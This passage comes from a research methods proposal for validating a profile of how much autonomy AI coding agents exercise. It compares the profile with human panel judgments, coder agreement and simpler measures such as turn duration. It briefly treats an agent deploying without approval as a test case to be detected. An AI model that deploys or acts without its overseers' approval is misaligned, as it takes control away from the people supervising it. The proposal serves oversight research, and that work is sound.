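A good test would compare the profile with judgments from people who have never seen it. Researchers could start with public records such as *SWE-chat*, which has sessions from hundreds of people using eight well-known coding agents. Finding enough coding sessions is no longer a serious obstacle, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real ones. But people who share their sessions may supervise agents differently from people who don't, and almost all of these sessions are programming. The study would also need volunteers who use agents for tasks such as customer service or accounting.

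Two coders would independently fill in a profile for each session. The researchers would report the coders' agreement for each column, both as a plain percentage and corrected for chance. *You Shall Not Pass!* offers two useful precedents. One of its human raters had no part in designing the automated classifier they were checking, and its analysis accepted answers that fell between two levels.

A separate panel of experienced users would read pairs of complete sessions and judge which agent did more on its own, first for each function and then overall. Comparing two sessions is easier than scoring one out of ten. Half of the panel would get this reference's definition of exercised autonomy and half would get none, since a definition that matches the profile's columns would bias the results toward the profile. For some sessions, the researchers would also ask the agent's supervisor what they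 were watching and what they had decided, because no log contains that.

The researchers would then check how often the profile matches the panel's choice of session, and whether it does so more often than turn duration, the share of unapproved calls, a model-given score or code inspection. Cihon and colleagues suggested comparing code inspection with assessments of running agents. For the overall comparison, the researchers would estimate the profile's weights from half of the pairs and test them on the other half. With 200 pairs in the test half, 75 per cent agreement would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a lead of one or two points over a simpler measure would be weak evidence that the profile is better. If turn duration did just as well, the profile wouldn't be worth the extra work for ranking deployments.

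Some pairs should be two versions of the same session with one detail changed. The panel and the profile should both change if the agent deploys without approval, but not if it only runs faster. The evidence grades need a separate check, following the result from Naik and colleagues. Some coders would get only the settings and documentation, and others the complete logs. If the grades work, entries marked C should often change once coders see the logs, while entries marked A should hardly change when another coder reviews them with additional records.
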